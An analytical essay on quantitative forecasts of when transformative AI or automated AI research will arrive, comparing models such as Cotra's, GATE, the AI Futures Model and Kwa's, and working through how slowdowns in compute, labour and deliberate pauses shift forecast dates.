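Most current forecasting models descend from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors report. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a model comparable to the human brain, and when somebody could afford it. Her median for transformative AI was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project. She expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run to double every two years until it reached about 1% of US GDP. Her forecast already included a financial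 limit, because after that point spending could grow only as fast as the economy.

Cotra's forecast underestimated growth in effective compute. Its rates, including a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every two to three years, imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Davidson's later model started from a similar figure, but *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* puts the actual rate at about 12-fold. A millionfold increase takes 15 years at the slower rate and less than six at the faster one. Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AGI, and with updated growth rates it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The error about the 2020s mattered more than any plausible slowdown in the 2030s would have.

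Other models limit growth in different ways. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* caps the total gain from better algorithms and ties investment in training to the growth of world output. *GATE* (2025), the economic model that implied a $25 trillion investment in AI, calculates investment from the growth that AI produces. If AI produces less growth than expected in that model, companies buy fewer chips, which slows AI further. With GATE's median settings, AGI arrives in 2034.

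### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model takes as given that compute and human staff at the leading AI company will grow more slowly over time. The project expects this because of limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy, which pessimists also cite. When it replaced its earlier model in December 2025, its forecast for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Slower growth in compute and staff accounted for about one year of that shift. Including the compute that experiments need added about another year, and most of the rest came from expecting less help from AI before it could do all the coding.

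Lifland and Kokotajlo give a good example of how assuming slower growth in compute and staff changes a forecast. By early 2026, AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that pace, the step from full automation of coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Allowing for the slower growth moved the start to mid-2028, a delay of somewhat more than six months, and the end to mid-2030, a delay of a year. The end moved further because more of the slow period comes before it.

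The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since, but not because of compute. In April 2026 it moved its median dates for AI that outperforms top experts about a year and a half earlier, which it said was mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In August it was still using December's figures for compute and staff, although one forecaster, Brendan Halstead, had become more optimistic about investment. Given how much companies spent in 2026, the model may now assume too little compute for the next few years.

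By November the question had become almost irrelevant to the group's nearest milestone. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, a compute slowdown in 2029 cannot delay it, though it could still delay what comes afterwards. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence from Anthropic concerns only automating AI research. Matching experts in other fields may require data that companies cannot collect quickly, however good their automated researchers are. Tadepalli also thinks that more compute for experiments probably caused part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, less of that acceleration would continue during a chip shortage.

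### Kwa's eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to see what any one assumption does. Kwa built a version with eight, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its main equation is

growth rate of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ ÷ S^β

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ measure how much extra labour and compute help, while β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. People work only on tasks AI cannot do, so automating half the tasks doubles the number of people on each remaining task. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100% but never reaches it.

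Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Growth then falls to twofold in 2030 and declines gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. Kwa also assumes that the number of researchers doubles each year until 2029 and grows by 10% a year after that. Kwa gives both the middle and the end of 2032 as the median date for 99% automation.

The assumption about compute is cautious for the next few years, since the leading companies' compute has been growing faster than the global rate of 2.6-fold a year that Epoch AI measured.

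Solving the equations with the middle value of each of Kwa's ranges gives December 2032, close to the published median. The same calculation with other assumptions shows how much of that date depends on the slowdown:

| Growth from 2029 | 99% automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| Compute still grows 2.6-fold a year and staff still double | Late 2031 |
| Kwa's assumptions | Late 2032 |
| Compute grows 1.5-fold a year, staff as in Kwa's model | Late 2034 |
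| Compute as in Kwa's model, staff shrink 1% a year | Late 2032 |

Kwa's slowdown therefore delays the milestone by about a year. If budgets stopped growing altogether, better chips would still provide roughly 1.5-fold growth, and the delay would be three years. A reader who finds that likely should move Kwa's date back by only two years, since it already includes one year of delay. On these middle values, a complete halt in compute growth would delay the milestone by decades, because ideas would keep getting harder to find and little would make up for it.

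Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will give superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. That seems too confident. With growth of 1.5-fold a year and average values for everything else, the date is already late 2034, and a slightly higher β would move it past 2036. Kwa's own tests show that the date depends most on β and on how much more capable AI must become to automate each further share of the work, and nobody has measured either well.

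None of these models contains a term for population or age. The AI Futures Model and Kwa's include only the staff of AI companies, and the *Direct Approach* could reflect ageing only through slower growth in world output. The omission hardly matters for dates this close. In the last row of the table, a workforce that shrinks by 1% a year instead of growing by 10% delays the milestone by less than a month. The omission would matter in a model meant to cover 2100, but these models are not much use that far ahead.

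### An illustrative calculation

A much simpler example shows what a slowdown does to a whole range of dates. Suppose that from the end of 2026 AI advances by 2 units a year, and that transformative AI is equally likely to be any distance from 2 to 22 units away. The units have no meaning outside the example. By the end of 2035 AI has advanced 18 units, so the chance that it has arrived is

(18 − 2) ÷ 20 = 80%

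Now suppose that progress halves after 2028. AI advances 4 units in the first two years and 7 in the next seven, for a total of 11, and the chance falls to

(11 − 2) ÷ 20 = 45%

Somebody who gives even odds to such a slowdown should take the average of the two, 62.5%. The same method gives the other figures in the table:

| | No slowdown | Even odds | Certain slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2028 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
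| Chance by the end of 2030 | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Chance by the end of 2035 | 80% | 62.5% | 45% |
| Chance by the end of 2040 | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Even chance of arrival by | End of 2032 | Spring 2034 | End of 2036 |
| 90% chance of arrival by | End of 2036 | End of 2042 | End of 2044 |

The chance for 2028 is the same in every column because the slowdown has not begun by then. With even odds of a slowdown, the median is a little over a year later, but the date by which the chance reaches 90% is six years later. So a later slowdown leaves the early dates unchanged and delays the late ones. A forecaster who responds to these arguments by adding three years to every date makes the early dates too late and probably leaves the late ones too early.

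Published forecasts have the same lopsided shape. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would automate coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. The last two dates are more than fifty years apart, compared with five years for the first two. Much of that long tail reflects general doubt about the model, but slower growth in inputs also contributes. The AI Futures Project told a reader that evidence for later dates might make it less certain, partly because compute and labour grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the same uncertainty over a longer period.

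Halving the pace of progress is a severe assumption. It matches Whitfill and colleagues' result for a halving of compute growth, which assumes that better algorithms depend entirely on compute. If the pace fell by only a quarter, the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2035 would be 62.5% if the slowdown were certain and about 71% if it had even odds of happening.

The example also leaves out acceleration. If AI research assistants raise the pace to 3 units a year in 2027 and 2028, and a shortage of compute then cuts it to 1.5, the chance by the end of 2028 doubles to 20%. The chance by the end of 2035 is then 72.5%, not far below the 80% for steady progress. Two fast years before the slowdown would offset most of its later effect. This is one reason the dispute over METR's findings at Anthropic matters more for forecasts than exactly when chips or power run short.

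### Why separate delays do not add up

Adding together separate delays for chips, money, power and ageing usually counts the same lost time more than once. A data centre needs a building, chips and electricity, and companies can work on all three at once. If the chips come a year late, the building 18 months late and the power two years late, the site opens two years late, not four and a half. Epoch AI points out that companies also build very large data centres in phases, so some of the computing power can be in use while construction continues elsewhere on the site.

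Growth rates behave in a similar way when each input sets its own limit. Suppose compute would grow fourfold a year without limits, but finance allows only 2.5-fold growth, chip factories threefold and power twofold. Compute then grows twofold a year, and a thousandfold increase takes ten years instead of five. Adding the three delays, each calculated separately, would give almost nine extra years instead of the actual five. A shortage of money can also ease other shortages. If investors lose confidence, companies order fewer chips and need less electricity, so the queue for grid connections gets shorter.

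Adding the separate delays can also underestimate the total. Spending and price-performance multiply each other, so if one stops growing, losing growth in the other causes a longer delay. In the rounded example at the start, a thousandfold increase in training compute takes 4.3 years. It takes 1.1 years longer if chips stop improving and nine years longer if spending stops growing, which add up to about ten years. If both happen, the delay is almost 34 years, because only the length of training runs is still increasing, and that cannot continue for long.

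The chance of a shortage also depends on how closely the inputs are linked. With four inputs that each have an 85% chance of staying on trend, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one shortage is 48% if the inputs are independent and 15% if a single event would cause all four shortages. The true chance is somewhere between, because some events would affect several inputs at once. A deep recession would hit investment, chip factories and power projects together, and so might a year in which AI products disappointed customers.

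Ageing is especially easy to count twice because it acts mostly through the other inputs, by delaying data centres or raising the cost of power stations. A forecast that already assumes those delays and higher costs includes much of the effect of ageing. A separate allowance for ageing makes sense only for effects the forecast leaves out, such as fewer scientists in the second half of the century.

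It is better to combine the limits into one path for compute, with a range around it, and calculate the delay once from that path. The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model both do this, although their paths are largely educated guesses.

### Slowing AI on purpose

Governments or AI companies could also slow progress deliberately, and many forecasts leave this out. Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible, and Lifland and colleagues attach a similar condition to their dates for 2027. IFP, a US think tank, reports that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes four options, starting with a compulsory temporary pause on improving the most advanced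 models. The government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation and not a prediction, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Unlike a shortage that begins in 2029, a pause could start next year and change the earliest dates. It could also end suddenly, and if companies had kept building data centres, they would then have far more compute and progress might be very fast. IFP wants talks with China on how to manage the risks, but it also wants Congress to make sure that companies can build data centres in the United States. In the illustrative calculation, a two-year pause from the end of 2028 would lower the chance by the end of 2035 from 80% to 60%. A forecaster who gave such a pause a one-in-five chance would lower it to 76%. That adjustment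 should be separate from any for chips, money, power or ageing.
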